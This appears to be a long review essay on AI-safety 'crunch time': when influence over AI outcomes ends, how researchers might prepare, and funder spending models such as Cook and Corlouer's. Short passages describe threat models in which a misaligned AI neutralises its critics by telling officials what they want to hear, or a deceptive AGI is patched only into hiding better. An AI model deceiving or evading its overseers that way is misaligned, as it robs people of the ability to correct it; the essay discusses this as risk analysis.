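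AI might also be good at persuasion and little else. Public debate could then become so tribal that governments and AI companies stop listening to warnings. The people trying to reduce the risk could also fall apart as a community, or get worse at finding the truth and choosing good plans. Kokotajlo develops this scenario in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*. Movements could use software that learns from millions of conversations which arguments work on whom, both to persuade outsiders and to keep their own members loyal. Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and moderate damage, but thought even a local decline in judgement would leave less time to act. Saving money does not protect against this, because the people in charge of it would be worse at deciding how to spend it.

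Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, from December 2020, argues that the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. AI might improve so suddenly that this point would arrive before growth could speed up. AI might also take political or military power first. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser.

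An AI with the wrong goals might not need to take power. Neutralising the few people who oppose it could be enough, and Kokotajlo describes them as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If important people already believe that the safety methods worked, the AI only has to agree with them. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use less capable AI to win the same argument.

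Other routes on the list would be just as hard to see in economic figures. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves. Someone might use AI to cause a global catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up the world economy. Research tools might improve so fast that a decisive invention appears before earlier ones have reached the market. Kokotajlo also allows for routes nobody has thought of, and accepts that economic growth could speed up first, perhaps years earlier.

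As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone watching output for a sign of European dominance would have been about 150 years late. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the analogy is loose, but it is a fair reason not to use Christiano's output-based test of takeoff as an alarm.

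### Whether there is a single date

A reader of *The date of AI Takeover* objected that no such date exists in the world, because "too late" depends on what you can do. For example, the moment when you can no longer stop a falling ball with a net depends on the strength of the net. The reader added that a pessimist should think much of the opportunity has already gone, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment.

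Kokotajlo replied that the term refers to the influence a particular group has now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence disappears. The original post also allows that the loss could be gradual, taking several years, and may have already begun. Another reader noted that people will understand the problem better over time, which could make some of their efforts more effective even as their options narrow.

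The objection is right, and planners can use it. Each kind of action has its own last useful starting date. Suppose, for illustration, that influence over the outcome ends in January 2030. A law that takes two years to pass and enforce must be started by January 2028. A research project that needs six months of fundraising and a year of work must start by July 2028. A clear signal in early 2029 would come too late for both, though an employee could still warn the public about a particular system.

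### Signals that are too late or too weak

Yudkowsky thought the only undeniable sign would be a running AGI. In Kokotajlo's first example, a running AGI exists and it is already too late. If both are right, people who wait to be certain will wait past the point of no return.

Acting on weaker signs is also risky. Someone who took AlphaGo's victory in 2016 as the start of a five-year crunch, and spent everything over those five years, would have run out in 2021. Still, planners should spend sooner if they doubt they will recognise crunch time. Suppose a unit of money does three times as much good in crunch time as it does otherwise, and is worth nothing if the planner misses crunch time altogether. Suppose also that, if crunch time hasn't begun, the planner has a 90 per cent chance of catching it later. It is then worth spending once the probability that crunch time is under way passes about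 36 per cent. If the chance of catching it later is only 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 14 per cent.

A warning that everyone recognized would also draw everyone's money and attention. Yudkowsky notes that alignment would then probably no longer be neglected, so each additional person working on it would contribute less. So the best time to act may well be while the evidence is still disputed.

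Crunch time might pass without anyone noticing. Each new system would be slightly better than the last, people would explain away each milestone, and influence would decline over several years with no obvious moment to start spending. Better forecasts might not help much, but regular spending or a fixed review date would, because neither depends on someone declaring an emergency.

It was also possible that only insiders would notice, as Fermi's team did. Yudkowsky thought there was a significant probability that outsiders would see little until the equivalent of Hiroshima. The people who knew would be inside one company or government project, while most of the money and political influence set aside for crunch time would belong to people outside it. These resources would be of little use unless someone inside could tell the outsiders in time and they had reason to believe it.

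If everyone notices that crunch time has come, but too late, neither good information nor willingness to act will help. The only protection is to agree on earlier triggers and accept some false alarms. A slow-moving foundation needs an earlier trigger than one that can pay the same week.

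## Preparing for "final crunch time", and the objection that no such period may exist

An early trigger only helps people who have already prepared. In March 2021, Eli Tyre tried to list what alignment researchers should have ready for "final crunch time", the last few months or years before transformative AI.

Tyre started from a claim that people sometimes make about alignment, that most of the useful work will happen in the final stretch before AGI. While AGI is far away, it is hard to tell which work will be useful, as Ord had argued. Near the end, researchers will know roughly what AGI looks like and can quickly test methods on similar systems. People usually conclude that today's research matters because later research will build on it, but Tyre thought this was too narrow. If the claim is right, the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would be working at the end, and those people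 would need more than research to build on.

Tyre described the post as brainstorming and didn't try to prove the claim. One reader doubted it, because good alignment work might be just as hard to recognise a week before transformative AI as it was in 2021. The reader couldn't think of any safety research that was possible on GPT-3 but impossible on GPT-1, a much weaker predecessor. That example is unconvincing, since nobody can study how a model hides its plans until there are models that can plan. The doubt is still reasonable, because researchers may understand a problem better without knowing how to solve it.

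### What Tyre wanted researchers to have ready

Researchers need to be working at the frontier of AI by crunch time, and that takes the longest to arrange. A reader of Tyre's post argued that alignment researchers should already hold powerful positions at a company by the time it is about to deploy transformative AI. The reader's reasoning was that if outsiders learn of the deployment, many other people will probably have learned of it too, and they will all want influence over the company. Another reader wanted people who work on policy to hold such positions too.

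Tyre expected the work to change. Alignment research in 2021 was mostly abstract, though a reader objected that OpenAI and DeepMind already did fairly concrete work. One reason was that some researchers thought fixing each visible failure would only push an AI towards failures nobody could see, so they wanted a theory that could rule out failures in general. The other was that existing AIs weren't capable enough for researchers to learn much from them. As of 2026, this second reason mostly no longer applies.

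For the final stretch, Tyre imagined a "sandbox" where researchers could quickly build many kinds of AI, train them in different ways and look inside them. Another AI would watch all the experiments and pick out general principles, and a theorem prover would turn those into exact criteria for judging a design. Tyre wanted people to practise this fast experimental work in advance.

They should also study in advance. The obvious subjects are machine learning, methods for looking inside models, and the mathematics of probability and causality. Tyre was less sure about neuroscience, geopolitics and computer security. Readers added public speaking and persuasion. One mentioned Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who found that handwashing prevented deaths in hospital but left it to students to write up the discovery, and whose colleagues took him for a crank. Tyre also wanted research teams to improve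 their methods, for example by noticing early that a line of work is unproductive.

Some habits are too expensive for normal life but might be worth the money during final crunch time. Tyre's example is paying someone to always be nearby, so that a researcher can talk through a problem the moment it comes up. Tyre suggests spending a week or a month every year trying to be as productive as possible at any cost. People would learn how to spend money on productivity, and they might find a few habits worth keeping all year.

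Finding the right amount of rest takes similar experiments. With so much at stake, people will be tempted to work past the point where another hour does more harm than good. Even those who avoid this may rest only enough to function, which is probably less than would get the most done. Yudkowsky once mused that his research seemed better after two days off. Anyone can test for a pattern like that in an ordinary year, but not with only six months left.

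New AI tools might arrive every month or faster, and someone has to learn to use them. A commenter on the post estimated that it takes a few weeks to get the full benefit of an important tool. Three weeks of learning takes up about 2 per cent of a researcher's time if such a tool arrives every three years, and about 70 per cent if one arrives every month. Tyre suggested that some people work full-time on turning new developments into practical routines and teaching them to researchers, which looks sensible given these figures.

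Finally, Tyre worried that a few hundred people might believe the whole future depended on them, and that they could respond by deceiving themselves, working frantically or sinking into depression. Tyre wanted them to stay steady enough to make hard decisions sanely, but admitted not knowing how anyone learns this. Kokotajlo suggested looking at how armies train medics and officers, then added that armies may mostly rely on choosing the right people. If so, organisations should be deciding now whom they would put in charge.

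### Drills, and who declares the emergency

Kokotajlo also proposed drills. People at AI Impacts had talked about spending a day or a week acting out a scenario, such as one where DeepMind has announced an AI that passes the Turing test and will demonstrate it in a week, two journalists want interviews, and there is an emergency meeting at five o'clock. AI Impacts never tried it. In another version, called a "snap drill", a team takes its goals for the next two months and sees how much it can do in a week.

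Kokotajlo thought imagining near-term scenarios would be useful even if none of them happened and AGI was decades away. Another suggestion was to keep official lists of known safety problems and strategies, so that anyone could use them to check a developer's explanation of why its system was safe.

Unlike a drill, a real crunch may begin without anyone declaring it. Chris Leong asked who would declare crunch time, in what situations and how far in advance, and whether there should be different levels. Leong also wondered whether declaring it might attract unwanted attention. If people leave these questions until crunch time, they could spend much of it arguing about them.

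*Case for emergency response teams* (2022), by Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech, contains the most detailed answer, though it covers many kinds of disaster. Kulveit had left alignment research for a year to work on Covid-19. Their group, Epidemic Forecasting, was often short of project managers, and they thought it would have done much better if its members had trained together before the pandemic.

One proposal was for 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90 per cent sure they could switch to emergency work at two days' notice. They would train together for one or two weeks a year. A dormant organisation would already have its legal papers, managers and some money in the bank, so it could hire people at once. Somebody would watch for risks full time and call up the right team when one passed a clear and fairly low threshold.

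By October 2022 the project had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists. Then, according to Kulveit, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX never paid its grant. Other funders turned down a request for a few hundred thousand dollars, some because they saw little use in preparing for turbulent periods. Other people have since tried to revive the idea, but each gave up, according to *ALERT*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund. The *Sentinel funding memo* from November 2024 describes a newer attempt, in which forecasters watch current events and alert an emergency team when they think the risk is high enough.

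Kulveit and Leech expected the best people to be too busy to wait for an emergency, so they proposed reservists with other jobs. A reserve still needs permanent staff, whom funders have to pay through years without an emergency.

### The people who put the work off

In the bluntest reply to Tyre, a commenter predicted that the sort of person who says nobody can possibly work on the problem yet will later say that it is too late for basic research and that everyone must make do with the strategies they already have.

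This is a guess about character, and both excuses could be true. People might not have known enough in 2021 to choose the right research, and they might not have enough time to do it in the final year. They would then have to do some of it early, knowing that much of it would probably be wasted.

Steven Byrnes develops the objection in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*. He accepts that some safety work has to come at the end, since nobody can check a system's code for bugs before the code exists. But he disagrees that later researchers' greater knowledge is a reason to move resources from today's research to that later work. Those researchers will also be in a hurry, because if they don't deploy their AGI soon, somebody less careful probably will. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't let them finish a hundred times sooner, and the people they hire in a rush will need training.

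They could also misread what they see. Suppose a team finds that its nearly finished AGI deceives people. The team might apply a fix that seems to work but only makes the system better at not getting caught. Or it might realise that its whole approach is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

Byrnes is just as critical of people who want AGI sooner so that this informative period can begin. Hastening AGI would be like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for years. They would do the same work at the end, but without whatever they could have achieved in the meantime.

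How much early work matters also depends on how it combines with later work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes two possibilities. Suppose early researchers produce 10 units of progress and later researchers, with AI help, produce 1,000. If the two add up, doubling the early work raises the total by about 1 per cent. If early work multiplies later work, because later researchers use it to decide what to ask, doubling it doubles the total. Early work on the basic concepts of alignment probably multiplies later work to some extent, whereas experiments that later researchers could repeat in an afternoon mostly add to it.

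### What an emergency should change

Many of Tyre's suggestions involve changing how people live and work, and some people in AI safety had already made big changes. In July 2022 Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, asked in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* which of these changes made sense.

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep and exercise, running up debt or calling in favours from friends, but this leaves them worse off later. Whether it is worth doing depends on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to stay up, but someone with a year should sleep.

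It also matters whether anyone knows what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly take a mind-numbing job with long hours, because they know the money will solve the problem. Without a reliable plan, general abilities are more likely to be useful than whatever people would gain by running them down. Salamon thought people had poor plans for making AI safe, and this mattered more to the argument than any view about when the riskiest period would come, which might be in a couple of years or in more than thirty.

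So Salamon wanted people to develop strengths that would help in many situations, such as honesty with one another, engineering skill and practice at finishing group projects, whether or not the projects were about AI. Salamon still thought people should do the obvious alignment experiments if they could do so without burning out. Salamon knew of people who were wearing themselves out on more or less random machine learning internships because they thought they had to, given AI risk, and of others who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies.

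In a comment under the essay, Salamon (2022) suggested one reason people see so many emergencies. Messages that call for immediate action also tend to call for sharing, so they spread whether or not they are true. People also make worse decisions when they feel rushed. Salamon advised treating such messages a bit like requests for money, and checking them in a slow, reflective mood.

Living in a permanent emergency also harmed Salamon personally. Around 2016 Salamon wanted to try for a child but put it off, expecting AI to arrive soon and hoping to help make it safe. The decision seemed sound to friends and, after much introspection, to Salamon. Salamon describes then falling into a kind of depression that was hard to notice directly and made it difficult to care about anything.

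Another reader, Rob Bensinger, liked the essay but thought many people needed nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking. Bensinger also disliked treating AI risk and ordinary life as separate subjects, since parents who want their children to reach college age have a direct interest in whether AI kills them.

All of this rests on personal observation, and nobody has measured how many people burn out or what they would otherwise have achieved. But the point about timescales is hard to dispute, and it limits what Tyre's trial weeks can show. Sustaining an extreme effort for one week doesn't show that researchers could sustain it for a final crunch time of two years.

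### When preparation stops paying

Salamon advises people to keep building general abilities, but at some point they have to use those abilities. One definition places crunch time at this switch, when direct effects become relatively more important than "P2B".

The abbreviation comes from *P₂B*, a forum post by Ramana Kumar and Kokotajlo, and stands for "Plan to P2B Better". The name contains itself because they argue that most good plans include steps towards making better plans. Someone with a goal can improve their own planning, get better options, or get more planners working towards the same goal. For a safety organisation, this might mean training staff, raising money and recruiting. Even glancing up from a phone to find the door counts, because it helps the person plan their next few steps.

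The definition of crunch time probably comes from a later post, *Replacement for PONR concept* (September 2022). PONR stands for "point of no return", and the new term was meant to serve a similar purpose.

A planner who only prepares will never reach the goal, so *P₂B* tells planners to take direct steps whenever obvious ones are available. In a comment, one of its authors added that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to focus mostly on P₂B and spend only a little effort on the goal itself. On this definition, crunch time is the period when focusing mostly on P₂B is no longer good advice.

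A simple example shows when the switch comes. Suppose a year of training would make a researcher 50 per cent more productive.

| Years left | Output without training | Output with training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The training stops being worthwhile when three years are left. A two-week course that makes the researcher 10 per cent more productive is still worth taking until about five months before the end. People should therefore stop different kinds of preparation at different times.

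In the example, preparation stops being worthwhile only because time is running out, which would also happen if important decisions came at a steady rate. So a researcher could be in crunch time by the P2B definition without any concentrated period of decisions.

### Hadshar on the distribution of decisions

Rose Hadshar's January 2023 post *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* examines whether there will be such a period. It describes crunch time as a hump in the distribution of important decisions that people can still influence. Influence varies a lot from person to person, since one person may be one introduction away from the US president and another may be six. Hadshar mentions only in a footnote that decisions nobody can predict are hard for anyone to influence.

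One reader's list of decisions shows that they are spread across many people and companies. Engineers choose what to reward a model for during training, and chip companies help determine which hardware everyone uses. Some decisions don't belong to anyone in particular. The reader thought, for example, that OpenAI would have trained ChatGPT differently if the public had strongly wanted it to be offensive and uncensored.

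If many important decisions do fall close together, Hadshar sees the term "crunch time" as useful for telling people when to switch to direct work, helping them coordinate, and conveying a lot of information briefly. A forecaster who thinks that 15 things have happened and that 50 more will probably follow can say so in two words. But people who hear only those two words can't tell which of the 15 things the forecaster might have got wrong.

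Hadshar then gives four ways the term could mislead. One is that it may cover situations with little in common. One person making one decision in a day and thousands of people making thousands of decisions over five years need different kinds of help.

There may also be no single concentrated period. Hadshar suggests that if different fields are busiest at different times, people could still use the term within one field, so AI policy staff in Washington and researchers on a particular safety problem would each have their own crunch time.

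People may remain unsure throughout the AI transition whether they are in crunch time. Even if AI companies kept no secrets, people might have incentives to believe what is convenient, and AI might be doing things strange enough to confuse everybody. In a comment on *Hinges and crises* (2022), by Kulveit and Leech, Donald Hobson imagines somebody in a lab having an idea and starting to write code. The code might lead to the next AlphaGo or to a runaway superintelligence, but outsiders would see only an expert who claims to have had a good idea.

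Even if some people become sure that crunch time has started, others may disagree. Hadshar distinguishes between a crunch that only one company knows about, one that 5 per cent of the educated public has noticed, and one that most of the world has noticed. People who expect AI very soon presumably think crunch time has started or is already over.

### Five, 48 and 65 per cent

Hadshar contrasts a probability that jumps from 5 to 65 per cent with one that hovers at 48, and the earlier spending example shows why the difference matters. As before, money does three times as much good in crunch time but is worthless if the planner misses it, and the planner has a 90 per cent chance of catching a crunch that hasn't begun.

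| Chance that crunch time has begun | Value of spending now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.10 | 2.57 |
| 48 per cent | 1.96 | 1.40 |
| 65 per cent | 2.30 | 0.95 |

If a planner's probability of being in crunch time jumps, the planner should clearly wait before the jump and spend after it. The planner should also spend if the probability stays at 48 per cent, but a committee that waits until crunch time is "more likely than not" would then never spend its money.

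Even if money did a million times as much good during crunch time, waiting at 48 per cent would make sense only if the committee had a better than 92 per cent chance of catching a later crunch. A committee whose estimate never moves has little reason to be that confident. But if crunch time lasts for years, it might get a second chance, and it can always spend part of the money and keep the rest.

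Better evidence would be more useful than more precise calculations. Hadshar had not seen any work on which concrete signs would show that a concentrated period was starting. When a reader asked what people should forecast, Hadshar replied that answering would take a research team and that forecasters had not agreed on the best indicators.

### A slow loss of influence

Hadshar's list of possible shapes includes a gradual decline in how much people can influence. Two years later Kulveit, who had proposed the emergency team, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how this could happen.

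"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can increasingly do this work at lower cost, each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it. But a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, and citizens who no longer earn wages have less power to object. People could lose control of their future even if no AI tries to take it from them.

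Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, between decisive risks, which come from an abrupt event on a huge scale, and accumulative risks, which build up through many smaller harms. Vredenburgh suspects that many people in debates about AI safety think too narrowly about how a threat to human survival might arise.

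If influence only declines, saving for later looks like a mistake. Suppose people lose 20 per cent of their remaining influence every year. After five years they have about a third left, so an hour of campaigning achieves about a third as much. Anything they save has to grow by 25 per cent a year to make up for the loss. Money in a bank won't grow that fast, but a few investments might, such as recruiting when a movement is still small.

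This is a serious objection to waiting for a peak, though a slow decline could still have busy periods. Governments might decide in a single year how to tax AI companies or whether AI systems may own property, and those laws could affect how quickly people lose influence.

### Several separate openings

Some people who want governments to restrict AI are hoping for a market crash. While AI companies are booming, they have plenty of money for lobbying, and politicians don't want to be blamed for ending the boom. After a crash, the companies would have less to spend, and voters who had lost money might want somebody held responsible. Regulation would then be easier to pass, though probably only until the industry recovered.

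Kulveit and Leech describe the same process in other crises, where policies that no politician would have discussed before become real options, and the results can last for decades. Airport passengers, for example, were still taking their shoes off long after the attack that prompted the practice.

A crash might happen years before AI becomes most powerful, and a serious accident or a leaked model might create another opportunity later. Smaller opportunities have already passed. A reader of the emergency team proposal listed several that had brought people together at short notice, including the European Union's plans to regulate AI, work on AI standards in the US and a new British strategy for national resilience.

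Planners should save resources differently if they expect several openings rather than a single peak. They may use up everything on the first opening if they mistake it for the only one, or let several good ones pass while waiting for the biggest. The people needed will also vary. After a crash, legislators need a draft law and somebody who can explain it, while engineers with a misbehaving model need other engineers.

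But a crash might also make things worse. Governments could rescue the companies instead of regulating them, or decide that AI had been overhyped and stop worrying about it. The hope that a crash would lead to regulation is more convincing when somebody has already written a law and found legislators willing to propose it.

### What is useful whatever happens

Hadshar is keen on scenario planning and on "plans in drawers", written in advance for events that would matter a great deal. A draft law, for example, would save weeks in a single crunch, when time is short. If there are several opportunities to pass it, its supporters can try again each time. If influence is slowly declining, they can put it forward immediately.

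Much of Tyre's list passes the same test. Hadshar picks out productivity, steadiness and the ability to learn new tools. The honesty and practice at working in groups that Salamon suggests would be hard to regret whatever shape the transition takes. Jobs inside AI companies are useful in most cases, though less so if competition leaves the companies little freedom to choose.

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (2025), Tegan Maharaj looks for measures that work at several scales, reinforce themselves and carry little risk of their own. The paper's suggestions include off switches, warning systems and ways for people to contact one another without AI. A town that can run its water supply without AI is better off after either a local or a global failure.

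Preparations that depend on one recognisable peak are harder to justify. A reservist waiting for somebody to declare crunch time may wait through an entire gradual decline. Kulveit and Leech partly avoid this problem by letting the yearly exercise deal with a real but minor problem instead of an invented one. The team would then get something done every year, and funders would see some results even if the big emergency never came.

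## How much money to keep back

Emergency teams and draft laws are cheap. A foundation's larger decision is how much of its remaining money to save for crunch time, since money it grants earlier won't be available then.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast funders should spend, and concluded that funders of AI risk work were saving too much. They also found, to their surprise, that a funder who expects a warning shortly before AGI should spend more in the years before the warning.

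### From money to a chance of success

The model has one funder, who controls all the money for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence is anything that gives the funder some control over how companies develop AI, from friendships with their staff to new laws.

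These are the main equations, with Cook's guesses filled in. Yearly spending is a on research and b on influence, in millions of dollars.

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Money, M | yearly change = rM − a − b |
| Research, R | yearly change = a^0.3 − 0.03R |
| Influence, I | yearly change = c × b^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I |
| Preparedness, S | S = (wR^0.3 + (1 − w)I^0.3)^(1/0.3) |
| Chance of success if AGI arrives at time t, Q | Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))) |
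| Overall score, U | U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt |

The return on money, r, starts at 20 per cent a year and falls towards 8.5 per cent, roughly the historical return on American shares. The small powers produce diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending yields only 23 per cent more new research, and doubling spending on influence yields 15 per cent more. (The full research equation also lets research become cheaper or dearer as it accumulates, but Cook's guess was that these effects cancel out.)

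Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in about 2.8 years, because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, so the factor c falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02. But people who already have influence find it easier to get more, which is why the equation includes I^0.3.

Preparedness combines the stocks of research and influence. The weight w sets how much research matters relative to influence, and the exponent of 0.3 means that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

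The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with preparedness at first, then quickly, then slowly again. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50 per cent chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. In Cook and Corlouer's medium case, the chance would have been 10 per cent if AGI had arrived in 2022. One more unit of preparedness adds about 0.9 percentage points at that level, but 2.5 points in the middle of the curve.

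Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the last equation covers every possible date. It multiplies the probability of AGI at each date, p(t), by the chance of success at that date, and adds up the results. It also discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, mainly because some other disaster might make the work useless. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

### Between 5 and 35 per cent a year

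Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median AGI dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the approximate share of capital that a funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending 1 to 3 per cent.

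A harder problem raises the spending rate when AGI is close and lowers it when AGI is far away. If the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. The funder has to spend heavily to get off the bottom in time if AGI is expected in 2030, but can let the money grow first if AGI is expected in 2050.

The best plans improved the score by 1.6 to 39 per cent compared with spending 4 per cent a year forever. The smallest gain was in the hard case with a median date of 2050, where the exact spending rate matters little.

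A month later Cook reran the model with nearly all the inputs randomised and looked for rates that did well across the range. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent before then and 6 per cent afterwards. These figures came from a small number of runs, but they are probably more useful than the table, because no funder knows which of its nine cells applies.

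### What an alarm would be worth

Cook and Corlouer added a fire alarm for AGI to the model, although Yudkowsky had argued that none would ever sound. When the alarm sounds, the funder learns exactly how much time is left and can immediately spend part of the remaining money.

A short alarm, in which the funder spends 10 per cent of the money over six months, raised the score by 36 per cent compared with no alarm. A long alarm, in which the funder spends 20 per cent over a year, raised it by 56 per cent. Starting with 50 per cent more money raised the score by only 22 per cent.

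In the model, the best plan when an alarm is coming was to spend more beforehand rather than save more, partly because last-minute work builds on earlier work. A funder with twice as much research when the alarm sounds gets 23 per cent more new research from the same emergency spending. Researchers who already understand the problem can use a grant straight away, and officials who already trust an adviser may listen in a panic.

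The S-curve probably matters too. A funder who can count on some extra preparedness at the end is closer to the steep part of the curve, so each unit of earlier work is worth more. Extra starting money had a similar effect in the model, where richer funders spent a larger share of their capital each year.

Keeping money back also had little benefit. The funder could spend only a tenth or a fifth of it after the alarm, because investments take time to sell, payments take time to arrange, and the funder might suspect a false alarm. Cook guessed that even doubling emergency spending would produce only 3.5 per cent more research and 7 per cent more influence, because companies might exclude outsiders and people who think AGI is months away may not care much about money.

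The sizes of the 36 and 56 per cent gains are unreliable, however. One reader noticed that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the units of money. If research spending of $400 million a year is measured in millions, it produces about a fifth as much after the alarm as before (400^0.05 against 400^0.3, leaving aside the effect of existing research). If it is measured in billions, it produces about a quarter more. Cook accepted the error but pointed out that the main results assumed no alarm, so the table above is unaffected.

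### An illustration: two chances to spend

A much smaller model shows what a reserve depends on. Suppose, as an illustration, that a funder has 100 to spend and two chances to spend it, now and in crunch time. If the funder spends x now, the good done is

√x + q√(k(100 − x))

where q is the chance of recognising crunch time and k is how much more productive late money is. The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the money does twice as much good.

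The best split is the one where the last unit does as much expected good in either period. That happens when (100 − x)/x = q²k, so the share to hold back is q²k/(1 + q²k). With k = 4:

| Chance of recognising crunch time (q) | Share to hold back | Good done | Good done if the funder holds back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 11.2 | 10.6 |

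Late money is four times as productive as early money in every row, yet the right reserve ranges from 80 to 20 per cent. Because q, the chance of recognising crunch time, is squared, doubling it justifies as much extra saving as quadrupling the productivity of late money. A foundation with a large reserve should therefore pay somebody to watch for crunch time.

Holding back a middling share of the money limits the loss from misjudging q. A funder who held back half loses only about 5 per cent of what was possible if q turns out to be 1 or 0.25. Holding back 80 per cent when 20 per cent was right loses 20 per cent of what was possible, as does holding back 20 per cent when 80 per cent was right.

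Cook found something similar in a later estimate of the value of better AGI forecasts. The funder was choosing between forecasts with median dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed their spending to match, improved their score by about 40 per cent. The opposite change improved it by about 20 per cent. A funder whose confidence in one forecast moved by less than ten percentage points gained little or nothing. Better forecasts are therefore most valuable to people who are confident and wrong, but such people are unlikely to look for better forecasts.

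### One funder, a perfect alarm and guessed inputs

Both calculations assume a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider what everyone else will do, which can completely change the answer. Suppose funders together should spend 10 per cent of their money a year but spend only 3 per cent. A donor with 1 per cent of all the money should then give away all of it this year, rather than a tenth, because even that brings the total to only about 4 per cent.

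The two-period example also makes saving look somewhat better than it is, because it allows for missing crunch time but not for false alarms. A real funder would get a disputed signal that crunch time had begun, and might spend heavily on a false alarm and have less left for crunch time itself.

The model also relies on about 40 inputs. According to Cook and Corlouer, Cook spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each one, and sometimes no more. The starting pot of $4 billion was based on an estimate that people in effective altruism had $32.3 billion between them. Sam Bankman-Fried accounted for $17 billion of that, and his exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. The model assumed that savings would reliably grow by 20 per cent a year, so it could not represent such a collapse, though Cook's later random runs did let savings shrink.

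The model also assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last. One reader suspected that spending several times more in 2022 would have done harm, perhaps by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders lacked people to vet grants and good projects that could grow. They also left out research that other people would do anyway. They considered this omission the model's biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AGI to take decades.

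### Why Dickens's answer was lower

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows how much research is needed or when AGI will arrive, and everyone dies unless the donors have paid for enough research by then. In this model, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year.

With a median AGI date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year. With a median date ten years away, it is 5 per cent for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. With a median date a century away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years.

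The low rates seem to come mainly from Dickens's assumption that donors can do good with money left over after AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer's model gives leftover money no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model did the same, and its best plan spent much more each decade. So a funder choosing between 5 and 30 per cent first has to decide what money will be good for in a world with friendly AGI, and can't work that out from either model.

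Cook and Corlouer also built a second model that explicitly includes crunch time. In it, the funder has a growing stock of resources such as skills, people and trust, and can use them up on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. They call this "crunching", and define crunch time as any period with a lot of it. In the model, the funder should use up 5 to 10 per cent of the stock each year if the median AGI date is 2030, and at most about 3 per cent if it is 2040 or 2050.

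In every run, the heaviest crunching came after the single most likely date for AGI. The dates help explain this result, which one reader found so strange that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The 2030 case assumes a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2040. The curve Cook and Corlouer fitted rises quickly, peaks in about 2024 and then tails off over decades. The chance of AGI by that peak was only about 11 per cent, so it made sense to save most of the effort for later.

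The objection works better against the assumption that the stock grows by 40 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 20 per cent. Waiting is bound to look good at those rates. A movement that loses its biggest donor, or runs out of people who are easy to recruit, has much less reason to wait.

### What funders spent in 2025 and 2026

Funders have since sped up a great deal. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. For 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone. This was faster than its leaders had expected, as its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

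To turn this into a spending rate, we have to guess how much capital is available. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put their fortune at about $10 billion and their foundation, Good Ventures, at another $10 billion. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of Open Philanthropy's money was meant for AI risk, and estimated that its spending rate for 2021 was at most 2.6 per cent.

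| Share of the $20 billion meant for AI | Rate in 2025 | Rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 10.5% | 30% |
| Half | 3.5% | 10% |
| All | 1.8% | 5% |

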